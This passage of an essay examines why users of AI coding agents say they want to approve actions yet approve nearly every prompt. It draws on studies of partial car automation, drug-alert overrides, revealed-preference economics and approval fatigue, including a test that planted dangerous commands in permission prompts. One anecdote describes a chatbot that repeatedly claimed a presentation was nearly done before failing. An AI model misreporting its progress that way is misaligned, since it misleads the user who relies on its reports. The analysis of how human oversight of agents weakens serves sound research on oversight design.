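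Users can only push back against problems they notice. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that users kept, which is called "vibe coding". Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others. Yet a scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines of vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 where the person and the agent wrote the code together and 0.12 where the person wrote it all. Users complain within seconds about a button that does nothing, but a security hole can sit in a program for years. If a developer used complaints to decide how much freedom an agent should have, the agent could be given more freedom because its mistakes were hard to see.

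### Drivers who are supposed to keep watching

Partial automation in a car controls speed and steering on main roads, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver's job resembles that of a programmer who has switched off an agent's approval prompts but is still meant to monitor it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, has studied both what drivers say about these systems and how they use them.

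Drivers tend to say they prefer to stay involved. *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (IIHS, 2022) reports on a survey of more than 1,000 drivers. More of them preferred systems that require hands on the wheel than preferred hands-free ones. Respondents also overwhelmingly wanted to start each lane change themselves rather than let the car decide when to do it.

*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) describes a study in which ten volunteers drove a Volvo with partial automation for a month. By the end, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the automation as they had been at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS published these corrected figures after finding errors in how the video had been coded. Even with video, someone has to decide what counts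 as a lapse of attention.

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes a study of 29 Volvo drivers over a month. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. A third group, recruited because they drove a lot on motorways, were distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. Some people evidently relax as they come to trust a system, while others are often distracted from the start. The groups drove with different versions of the software, so IIHS could not say what caused the differences between them.

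The same publication describes 14 people new to partial automation who drove a Tesla for a month. If the car did not detect hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder, then escalated to louder and more urgent warnings if the driver did not respond in time. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%.

Drivers looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often around the time of each reminder. The escalated warnings alone would have suggested that they were becoming more attentive. They had learned how quickly they needed to respond, and a nudge of the wheel was usually enough. The warnings were also an unreliable sign that drivers had let go of the wheel, since about half of the 3,858 went to drivers who had at least one hand on it but were not moving it enough for the sensor.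 A log of answered permission prompts could mislead a software company in the same way, because it records that users responded but not whether they looked at the prompts.

The design of a system seems to affect how far people rely on it. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) surveyed about 600 regular users of three systems, none of which can safely drive without supervision. Of those who used Cadillac's Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving, 53% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The difference can't all be attributed to design, because the owners also differed in age and sex, and people who want to stop paying attention may choose a hands-free car. Even so, the figure for Nissan owners would be a poor guide to how Cadillac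 owners behave, and vice versa.

When the driver makes small steering adjustments, Nissan's partial automation system stays on, whereas Tesla's stops steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* suggests that sharing control in this way helps people stay involved. An AI agent could similarly let a user correct one step without stopping the whole task.

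### Robotaxis and the people who fear them

Robotaxis seem to be the clearest example of people doing what they say they would not do. In early 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA reported that about six in ten US drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and only 13% would trust one. That spring Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

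The two figures hardly conflict. Even if a different American had taken each of those rides, the passengers would have amounted to about 0.1 percent of the country's drivers. Waymo operated in only a few cities, and some passengers rode many times. A woman in rural Ohio who would never get into a robotaxi had no chance to refuse one, so her reluctance shows up in the survey but not in the ridership figures. To find out whether people overcome their fear when robotaxis are available, researchers would have to ask people in a city with robotaxis how they feel, record which of them ride, and then ask them all again.

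Passengers who take these rides also have good reason to rely on the car. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless vehicles with human drivers in the same areas and years, and found that the Waymo vehicles were involved in crashes serious enough to report to the police at a rate 68% lower. A camera could record identical behaviour from a Waymo passenger and the driver of a partly automated car if both were reading a book. Only the driver would be overrelying, because her car requires her to watch, while the Waymo is built to drive without the passenger's help.

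### Warnings and risk scores

Hospital software may also interrupt a doctor who is prescribing a drug to warn that the drug could interact with another medicine or that the patient is allergic to it. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed earlier research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts.

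Doctors who override alerts and programmers who approve an agent's prompts are both clicking past a message that interrupts their work, although only the programmers are relying on the computer when they do so. High override rates for alerts and high approval rates for agents may therefore have the same cause, which is that people tend to carry on with what they were doing. The number of interruptions also seems to matter. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit.

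Overriding an alert is often the right decision. Karen Nanji and colleagues, in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (2014), examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden just over half. Reviewers judged a sample of the overrides and considered 92% of those for allergy warnings appropriate, but only 12% of those for warnings about kidney function. A hospital that knew only its overall override rate could not tell which alerts to remove. Nanji and colleagues could tell because they checked the patients' records. Studies of coding agents rarely include a similar check on whether each approval was wise.

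In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to display some wrong scores, a rare case in which researchers knew that a computer had made mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the system's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

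Nobody had told the staff which scores were wrong, but they had other information about the family to compare with the scores. A programmer looking at an unfamiliar command may have nothing comparable. The staff's decisions changed after the county introduced the system, so they were still using the scores, but selectively.

A "wrong" score here is one that differs from the score the system would have produced without the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not establish what would have happened to each child under a different decision. Their evidence shows that experienced staff can notice when a score doesn't fit a case, but not that they make better decisions than the system.

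### Why one reliance rate is not enough

If a developer combined such records into one figure for how much people rely on an agent, and set the agent's autonomy to match, that autonomy would depend on what the developer counted. Even within Claude Code, users approve 97% of commands but only 61% of plans.

The average would also hide how people treat the few actions that matter most. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred concerns something serious, such as deleting a customer database. One group of users rejects half of the serious requests and 2.5% of the routine ones. Another group approves every serious request and rejects 3% of the routine ones. Both groups approve 97% of prompts overall, although only the first is exercising control over serious actions.

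Separating the figures by type of task helps only a little. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much autonomy they gave agents in eleven activities, including testing, planning and security work. Differences between the activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and each developer's own pattern of giving agents more autonomy in some activities than in others. A default of "high autonomy for testing, low autonomy for planning" would therefore suit many developers badly. Even for testing, where developers most often gave agents high autonomy, 12% kept the agent under close supervision.

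The same person's reliance on AI may also change from one day to the next. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. How closely people checked the agent's work depended on how much they trusted it, how important the task was, what could go wrong and how much time they had. The researchers advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A programmer who approves twenty commands in a hurry on Friday afternoon may want to read the same commands on Monday morning, but a product that had learned from her Friday approvals would no longer show them to her.

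## What can be inferred about preferences from behaviour

A product that hides a prompt because the user approved similar ones earlier uses her approvals as evidence of what she wants. Economists have inferred preferences from choices in this way since 1938, when Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference. They and their critics have also identified what an observer must assume to infer anything about a person's interests from her choices.

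### Samuelson's condition and Sen's objection

Samuelson wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether she was better off after prices changed, according to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*. His method relies on a consistency condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. The condition is that if a person chooses X when she could have had Y, she must not choose Y on another occasion when she could have had X.

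Two choices are enough to show that a user's behaviour does not follow a fixed ranking of the options. Suppose a payment agent's settings page offers "ask every time", "ask above £50" and "never ask", and a user picks "ask above £50". A week later an update removes "ask every time", and she picks "never ask". Both of the settings she picked were available both times, so a fixed ranking would have led her to pick "ask above £50" again. If she had, her choices would have revealed a preference for it over "never ask".

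Consistent choices do not by themselves show that a person is better off. If a shopper can still afford last week's basket but buys a different one, Samuelson's reasoning implies that she is at least as well off as before, but only if her tastes have stayed the same, she knew what was in both baskets, she made no mistake, and she was choosing what was best for herself. The weak axiom guarantees none of these conditions. For example, a user who approves every prompt satisfies it whether or not she reads them.

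People's choices are often inconsistent. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites two experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that violate standard models of rational preference. Some inconsistencies are sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness but would have taken it if there had also been an orange, though she likes apples just as much in both cases.

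In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made the broader objection that choice also reflects habit, duty and belief. A programmer might approve a command out of habit, as she dismisses cookie notices, or out of duty, because colleagues are waiting for her work. She might also approve a deletion because she believes the files will go to a recycle bin, so her approval isn't evidence that she was willing to lose them. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* explains Sen's further point that to "reveal" a preference presupposes an inner state that behaviour can express. Whether behaviour does express that state is an empirical question.

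Some economists avoid the problem by defining preference without reference to an inner state. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer write that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous (quoted in Hausman 2012, who disagrees). On this view, a user who approves every prompt prefers approving by definition. This view is coherent and may help a company predict her next click, but it gives the company no reason to think she would be better off with fewer prompts, because "preference" now means only the pattern of her clicks.

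### Why a record of approvals has many explanations

AI researchers call inferring a person's goals from her behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how much an observer can infer this way when the person makes mistakes of an unknown kind. They split any explanation of her behaviour into a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*. The reward function scores each action in each situation and represents what she wants. The planner turns those wants into actions, and includes all her biases and lapses. The observer sees only her policy, π, which is what she does in each situation, so an explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

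Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. To show this, they choose the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any hypothesis about what a person wants.

Suppose an agent makes only two kinds of request, safe and harmful, and a user approves all of them. At least three explanations fit the user's behaviour.

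| What she wants | How she acts on it | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| No control. Approving scores 1 and rejecting scores 0, whatever the request. | She picks the option with the higher score. | She approves everything. |
| Control. Approving safe requests and rejecting harmful ones scores 1, and anything else scores 0. | She pays no attention and presses "approve". | She approves everything. |
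| To stop the agent completely. Rejecting scores 1 and approving scores 0. | She always picks the option with the lower score. | She approves everything. |

The last explanation is absurd, but the log is as consistent with it as with the others. A longer log would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Suppose the agent adds a red warning to harmful requests and the user starts to reject them. She may have wanted control all along and not been looking, as most people would conclude, or she may still want no control and be rejecting those requests because she thinks her employer expects it. To choose between these explanations, the observer needs a belief about how warnings affect people.

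When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. The explanation that she wants nothing and simply behaves as she does adds little to that information, so it is among the shortest. A realistic explanation also has to include how her attention fades on a Friday and how cautious one bad experience makes her, which takes more code.

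Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't show whether she wants something or its opposite. Any explanation can be changed so that she wants the opposite of everything it says she wants, but consistently acts against her preferences. The two changes cancel out, so the new explanation fits her behaviour equally well and, written as a program, is only slightly longer.

The argument requires a programming language in which these basic changes are short to write, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic explanations are longer than the trivial ones. They base this partly on evidence that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and even within one person over time.

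Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inference is hopeless, since people routinely work out what others want. People do so by relying on beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which the pair call *normative assumptions*. If a developer assumes that people who install an agent want it to do something, the table's last explanation becomes unlikely. If the developer also assumes that nobody can read a forty-word request in a third of a second, fast approvals become evidence of inattention.

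A poor assumption about how people choose can be worse than none. Many methods assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to them. If a user approves 97 requests in 100, the odds of approval are about 32 to 1, which under this assumption implies that she values approving well above rejecting. If she approves harmful requests at the same rate because she isn't looking, the assumption implies that she likes them as much as the safe ones. More data would only increase confidence in this wrong conclusion.

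### What an unread approval shows

The table leaves out the effort of checking. A user who dislikes harm and makes no mistakes may still approve everything if checking takes too much of her time. For such a user, reviewing a prompt pays only if

*p* × *L* × *d* + *v* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful (no longer the planner), *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *d* is the chance that her review would catch the harm, *v* is the value she places on deciding for herself, and *c* is the cost of reviewing.

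Suppose an AI agent asks a user to approve each of its actions. One action in a thousand is harmful, each harmful action costs her $200, and she would catch 90% of them by reading the prompts. She places no value on deciding for its own sake. Reading a prompt saves her an average of $0.18 (0.001 × $200 × 0.9). If it takes 20 seconds and her time is worth $60 an hour, it costs her about $0.33, so she is right to approve the prompt unread.

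She still has a reason to want protection, because she can expect to lose $200 over a thousand prompts. An automatic check that was as good as her own review and cost one cent per prompt would save her $180 for $10, so she would gladly buy it. Her approvals show only that reviewing the prompts herself isn't worth it to her. A developer who concluded that she didn't care what the agent did would remove protection she would pay for.

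Small changes in the figures would reverse her decision:

- If she could review the prompt in ten seconds, the cost would fall to about $0.17, just less than the gain.
- If the possible loss were $400, the gain would rise to $0.36.
- If she valued making the decision herself at more than about 15 cents, she would review the prompt even with the original figures.

The last of these means we can infer from her approvals that control is worth less than 15 cents to her in this case. She might value deciding about a large payment far more.

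A two-second glance could also be worthwhile. It costs about three cents of her time, so it would pay for itself if it caught more than one in six harmful actions. Users who skim every prompt and reject the few that look odd could therefore be using their time well.

This reasoning assumes that the user knows the figures. If one action in a hundred were harmful but she believed it was one in a thousand, a review would gain her $1.80 and skipping it would be a mistake, yet the log would be the same. The log would also be the same if most of the loss fell on her employer or its customers and she ignored that part. A developer therefore has to learn what users believe about the risk from something other than their approvals.

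### Five conditions that make choices poor evidence

Economists face the same difficulty with pensions, where people's choices can cost them a great deal over a lifetime. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences from *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. It identifies five conditions that tend to make the two differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and delayed consequences. All five are common with AI agents.

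The clearest evidence concerns passive choice. At four companies where new employees had to sign up for a retirement savings plan, 25% to 43% had joined after six months. When the companies switched to automatic enrolment, that figure rose to between 86% and 96%. Employees could join or leave under both arrangements, so much of the difference came from people accepting the company's default. If most users of a coding agent stay in an automatic mode that is now the default, that is likewise weak evidence that they prefer it, even though they can switch with a single keystroke. The employees needed only to fill in a form, and many still kept the default.

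People may stay with a default that they themselves think is wrong. At one company, two-thirds of employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none of them did. Some users of agents probably also intend to tighten their permission rules but don't get around to it.

Complexity makes people delay decisions, pushes them towards simple options and adds random error to their choices. Beshears and colleagues cite a study of retirement plans in which participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional investment funds offered. A programmer who wants her agent to run tests but not access the network may face a page of rules about tools, folders and commands. "Allow everything" is much easier to understand, so some people who would prefer to allow some actions but not others will choose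 it.

Experience can correct mistakes if people get feedback. New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time a customer paid a fee, her chance of paying it again the next month fell by a third. AI agents give users much less consistent feedback. If one action in a thousand is harmful, about 61% of users who approve 500 actions will never approve a harmful one. Those users will have learned that approving is safe, and the other 39% may not have noticed the harm. Hearing about other people's losses doesn't seem to help much. After employees of Enron and two other companies lost retirement savings they had invested in their employer's shares, workers elsewhere did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' stock.

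Marketing affects choices even between nearly identical products. Beshears and colleagues point out that some funds tracking the same American share index charged ten times as much as others, and that differences in service did not explain the gap. An AI agent's developer likewise chooses what to call each setting, which one to recommend and what to promise about it. Users might choose "auto mode" less often if it were called "run without asking me". Neither name is neutral, so the share of users who choose the setting partly reflects the effect of its name.

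Delayed consequences can make one person's choices contradict each other. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with an investment that lowers well-being by 4 units and raises it by 6 in the next period. The person counts anything that isn't immediate at half its value. When she plans ahead, both the loss and the gain are in the future, so she values the investment at −2 + 3 = 1 and decides to make it. When the time comes, the loss is immediate, so she values the investment at −4 + 3 = −1 and backs out. Reading a prompt has the same structure, because the effort comes now and the benefit comes later, if at all. A user might switch prompts on when she sets up the agent and click through them a day later, so that her two choices reveal conflicting preferences.

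Beshears and colleagues suggest several ways to get better evidence from behaviour, such as making people choose without a default. When one firm required new employees to decide whether to join its savings plan, the enrolment rate was between the rates under opt-in and automatic enrolment, slightly closer to the latter. Beshears and colleagues also give more weight to the choices of experienced people if circumstances are stable. This advice applies less well to AI agents, because the underlying models change every few months and long use of an agent brings fatigue as well as knowledge.

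They also think a good model of decision-making should explain both a person's behaviour and what she says about herself. This helps with the user who says she wants control but approves everything. Wanting no control would explain only her approvals. Her approvals and her statement both make sense if she wants control but either finds reading prompts too much effort or has stopped paying attention. What she says narrows the possibilities, but it doesn't settle which of these two explanations is right.

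### Which choices to discard

If some choices are poor evidence, an observer could discard them and rely on the rest. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) provide a formal way to do this without making any claim about what a person truly wants. They define welfare directly in terms of choice. Roughly, option X is better for someone than option Y if she never chooses Y when X is available, a relation they call *unambiguous choice*. If her choices between two options conflict, the method does not rank those options.

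In their framework, a choice situation consists of a set of options and an *ancillary condition*, meaning any feature of the situation that may affect what the person chooses but that an outside evaluator would treat as irrelevant to how good the options are. Typical examples are the time of the choice, the order of the options and the default.

Suppose a user can choose an agent that asks first, one that acts and keeps a log, or one that acts without keeping a log. She chooses the first on Monday morning and the second on Friday afternoon. She never chooses the third when either of the others is available. If the day is an ancillary condition, the first two agents are unambiguously better for her than the third, but the method doesn't rank them against each other. Her developer can infer that an agent that acts without asking should keep a log, but can't infer whether the agent should ask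 first.

To get further, the developer has to discard either Monday's choice or Friday's. Bernheim and Rangel allow this "pruning" when, for example, a situation confuses or manipulates the person. A prompt that hides a dangerous command behind a harmless description would be an easy case, but Monday and Friday are harder. One could argue that she chose calmly on Monday, away from the pressure of work, or that she didn't appreciate how annoying the interruptions were until Friday. Bernheim and Rangel discuss the same dispute about choices that people make in advance and then reverse, and conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". The developer therefore needs a judgement about when people choose well, which is much the same kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found indispensable.

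Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with trying to avoid that judgement by going with whatever the person chooses most often. There are many ways to count choices, and people may decide best in a situation that is rare. Both problems apply to agents. A user might make one careful choice on a settings page and then approve two hundred prompts in a day. If every click counted equally, the approvals would outweigh the settings choice two hundred to one, and the company could increase that ratio by showing her more prompts.

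### Learning from choices or from instructions

Choices can still be very useful for predicting what someone will do. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI agent learns more from a person's past choices or from written instructions. Their 267 American participants first chose between two lotteries 13 times, for example between a certain payment and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them, and finally made 13 new choices themselves. The AI's choices could determine their bonus, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

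Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 each participant's first 13 choices and another copy that participant's written instructions. The copy with the choices correctly predicted 74% of the later choices, and the copy with the instructions predicted 71%, a statistically significant but small difference. A copy with no information about the participant got 65% right, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

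Most of the gap seems to come from the difficulty of writing rather than a limit on what words can convey. When Claude wrote a description of each participant's preferences from their first 13 choices, another copy of Claude that saw only this description predicted 73% of the later choices. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as the participants' instructions. A developer could help people state their wishes by drafting instructions from their choices and letting them correct the draft.

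Results varied widely between people. Learning from choices worked better for 46% of participants, learning from instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Excluding ties, 56% of participants picked the more accurate AI to act on their behalf, which is not significantly better than chance. Letting users decide whether an agent should learn from their behaviour or their instructions therefore won't ensure that they get the more accurate agent.

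An agent in real use will often have both a user's instructions and a record of her choices, and these will sometimes conflict. When the two copies of Claude disagreed, a third copy given both the choices and the instructions sided with the instructions 67% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of the cases where its own copies disagreed. Two agents with identical information about a user could therefore weigh her stated and revealed preferences differently, even if neither she nor the developer had decided that they should.

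The study can't show that choices are the better guide to people's welfare, because Ellis and Huang judged the AI against participants' later choices. If a participant made the same mistake in both rounds, an AI that copied the mistake scored higher than one that followed her better-considered instructions. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her words and actions differ, for instance because she gives too much weight to the present.

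Lotteries are also a favourable case for learning from choices. Participants had to choose actively, they could see each lottery's average payment and risk, and no company was trying to sell them one. Permission prompts have few of these advantages, and predicting users' answers to them is a much weaker test. A program that always predicted "approve" would match 97% of Claude Code users' answers while knowing nothing about them, but it would be wrong about every action they wanted to stop.

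## Finding out why answers and behaviour differ

At least six things could explain why people say that an AI agent should ask before acting and then approve nearly everything it proposes. Some are reasons to trust what people say and others are reasons to trust what they do, so a developer has to find out which apply. The developer can't tell which from a log of past choices, but can test the explanations by changing the stakes, the number of prompts or the options on offer, because they predict different responses to those changes.

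### Different questions and different stakes

A bank customer may want to confirm every large transfer with a code from her phone, even though she always approves them because she ordered each one herself. Her approvals show that she accepts the transfers, but they don't show that she would rather the bank stopped asking.

The stakes also often differ, as between the Global Dialogues questions and most of Claude Code's prompts. Someone can want to be asked about a large payment and find requests about routine commands a nuisance without being inconsistent. Claude Code's users behave roughly this way, since they reject plans far more often than single commands.

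To check whether different stakes explain the gap, researchers could ask the same people about the same actions. At the end of a day, they might show a programmer twenty actions her agent took and ask her to mark the ones she would have wanted to decide on herself. If she marks two, and the log shows that she paused over those two prompts and approved the other eighteen without pausing, her answers and behaviour agree. The agent should then ask about actions like those two and stop asking about the rest. If she approved all twenty at the same speed, different stakes can't be the whole explanation.

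They can't be the whole explanation for coding agents in general either, because people also approve commands that are plainly dangerous.

### Approval fatigue

In 2026 Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The share who did was about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic ran the study while deciding whether to make auto mode the default in Claude Code, and published the results when it announced the change.

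The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session accounts for few of the misses. If testers had stayed as alert as they were on the early prompts, they would have stopped about 179 commands, only 36 more than they did. Some of the decline may not be due to fatigue. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so careless testers may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth.

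Most of the testers who approved the dangerous command early in a session must have had some other reason. They may have picked up the habit of clicking "yes" in earlier work. They were also working in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a folder was deleted, and a programmer whose own files were at risk might check commands more closely. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

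Lack of knowledge is probably not the main reason that answers and behaviour differ. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that, over 40,000 plays of an informal web game, players deciding whether to approve an agent's commands caught about two in three threats. These players volunteered, saw different commands and knew to look for threats, so the comparison with Anthropic's testers is rough. Still, people who are looking for danger seem to find much more of it. The game's creator also concedes that some commands were impossible to judge without more context. For example, reading a programmer's shell settings is risky only if she keeps passwords there.

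People accept an AI system's mistakes even when they have had no time to get tired. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

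In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71% when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer incorrectly. When participants consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they adopted it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, although about half of its answers were wrong.

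A later experiment tested whether people could do better if they had a reason to. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, though they still accepted more than half. Much of the original acceptance was therefore within people's control, and not due to an inability to solve the puzzles. But the feedback also showed participants that the chatbot made mistakes, so they may have improved because they trusted it less as well as because they tried harder.

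A developer can isolate the effect of fatigue by planting a harmless test command after a randomly chosen number of prompts and giving some users a break first. If fatigue is the cause, users should catch fewer test commands after many prompts and more after a break. If that happens, their late approvals are poor evidence of what they want, and their stated wish for protection deserves more weight. Adding prompts would be a bad way to provide that protection, because the number of prompts caused the problem.

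### Trust that comes with use

People's behaviour may also differ from their earlier answers because they have since learned from using an agent. A newcomer who expects an agent to botch one task in ten will want to check everything. After three months of good results, she may reasonably check much less.

However, good results give her limited evidence about rare harms. Even if she would notice every harmful action, 300 harmless actions show only that the rate of harm is probably below one in 100. She can't tell whether the rate is one in 500 or one in 5,000, and the difference matters for an agent that moves money.

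Continued use doesn't always mean that people have found a system reliable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers, several of them from Google, collected video diaries and interviewed participants for about two hours in their homes and offices. Participants felt that using AI had increased their agency, meaning their ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. This feeling often mattered more to them than the chatbot's errors.

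One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her far more than it had failed her, including by helping her leave a religious cult. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice was just as relaxed, saying that his trust couldn't be broken because he had never had any.

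These users knew about the errors and still thought the chatbot worth using, which is a reason to take their behaviour seriously. However, Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, because people can feel more capable without learning any new skill. One participant believed that ChatGPT always wrote better than she did, and lost hours revising emails with it. The participants were also enthusiastic early users of chatbots, mostly before agents were common. A user can usually ignore a chatbot's mistaken answer, but an agent may act on its mistake, for example by sending an email, before the user can stop it.

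Many participants remained very sceptical about AI's effects on society, and some felt powerless to influence those effects. A survey about society and a log of their own AI use would therefore have given opposite impressions, even though nobody had changed their mind or behaved inconsistently.

Learning lasts longer than fatigue, so a user who has learned to trust an agent will still trust it the next morning, while a tired user should be more careful after a night's sleep. Someone who is learning from results should also check more after she sees a mistake, and check most in the tasks where the agent does worst. Her stated preference should change too. If experienced users still say that the agent should ask before every payment, but approve the payments unread, learning hasn't explained the gap between their answers and their behaviour. If their answers have moved closer to their behaviour,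 they are a better guide than newcomers for tasks where mistakes are easy to see.

### Self-control

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as having two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to what is in front of it. The deliberate self looks ahead, but decides only when the impulsive self isn't interested. The paper introduces the model with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. Her host concludes that she loves them and refills the bowl, although she was hoping he would take it away.

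Their model describes someone watching a series of items, such as short videos, on an online platform. Each video is worth *v* to the deliberate self while she still wants to watch, and her time is worth *W* elsewhere. After each video she wants to continue with probability *q*. With probability *p*, the impulsive self starts the next video before she can choose. Her expected welfare and the expected number of videos are

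welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

videos = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the videos she wants. The second covers the ones she watches after she has had enough, which give her nothing and use up her time.

Suppose *v* = 1.4, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. She wants five videos on average and gains 0.4 from each, so her welfare without impulses is 2. The platform then makes its videos harder to resist but no better.

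| Chance that impulse starts the next video (*p*) | Videos per visit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 7 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 0 | 0 |

Her use rises from five videos to seven while her welfare falls to zero. In the last row, her deliberate self foresees that a visit would leave her worse off (2 − 3 = −1) and stays away. To the platform, she seems to have grown steadily keener and then suddenly quit.

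If the platform had instead improved the videos so that she wanted seven on average and had no impulses, she would also have watched seven, but her welfare would have been 2.8. A company that records only viewing time can't tell these two cases apart, even if it wants to make its users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when more tempting content is also better content, some temptation can leave the user better off than none.

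Approving an AI agent's commands could be like starting the next video. A programmer might plan to read each command but approve it unread because the next result is one keystroke away and she wants to see it. The model isn't evidence that this happens, because it is a theory of media use. The evidence cited for it, such as experiments in which some people became happier after giving up social media, also concerns online platforms. The model also assumes, without showing, that the deliberate self's preferences are the user's real ones.

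The best sign of a self-control problem is that people want to restrict themselves. A developer could let users decide on Sunday whether deleting files should require a typed confirmation, with no way to turn it off before the next Sunday. A user who knows that she clicks through prompts too readily has a reason to accept, while one who thinks that reading them isn't worth her time does not. Some people don't recognise their own impulses, so a refusal is weak evidence that a user has no such problem. But if a user accepts, the developer has a good reason to follow her advance choice over her later clicks.

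### Collective traps

Someone with perfect self-control may still do what she wishes nobody did, because everyone else is doing it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, measured this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. The choices could have real financial consequences, so students had a reason to answer honestly. They valued three ways of giving up a platform for four weeks:

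- To leave alone while other students stayed, TikTok users needed an average payment of $55 and Instagram users needed $47.
- To leave when the researchers were also asking other participating students to leave, they needed $39 and $37.
- To have every participating student leave, themselves included, users would pay $24 for TikTok and $6 for Instagram.

The first figure is the usual measure of what a product is worth to its users, and it makes both platforms look valuable. The last figure suggests that the average user would be better off if she and her fellow students had never joined. The most common reason these users gave for staying was fear of missing out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), an earlier paper by the same four economists, points out that people can be caught in such a trap without lacking self-control, because each student is making the best choice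 available to her given what the others do.

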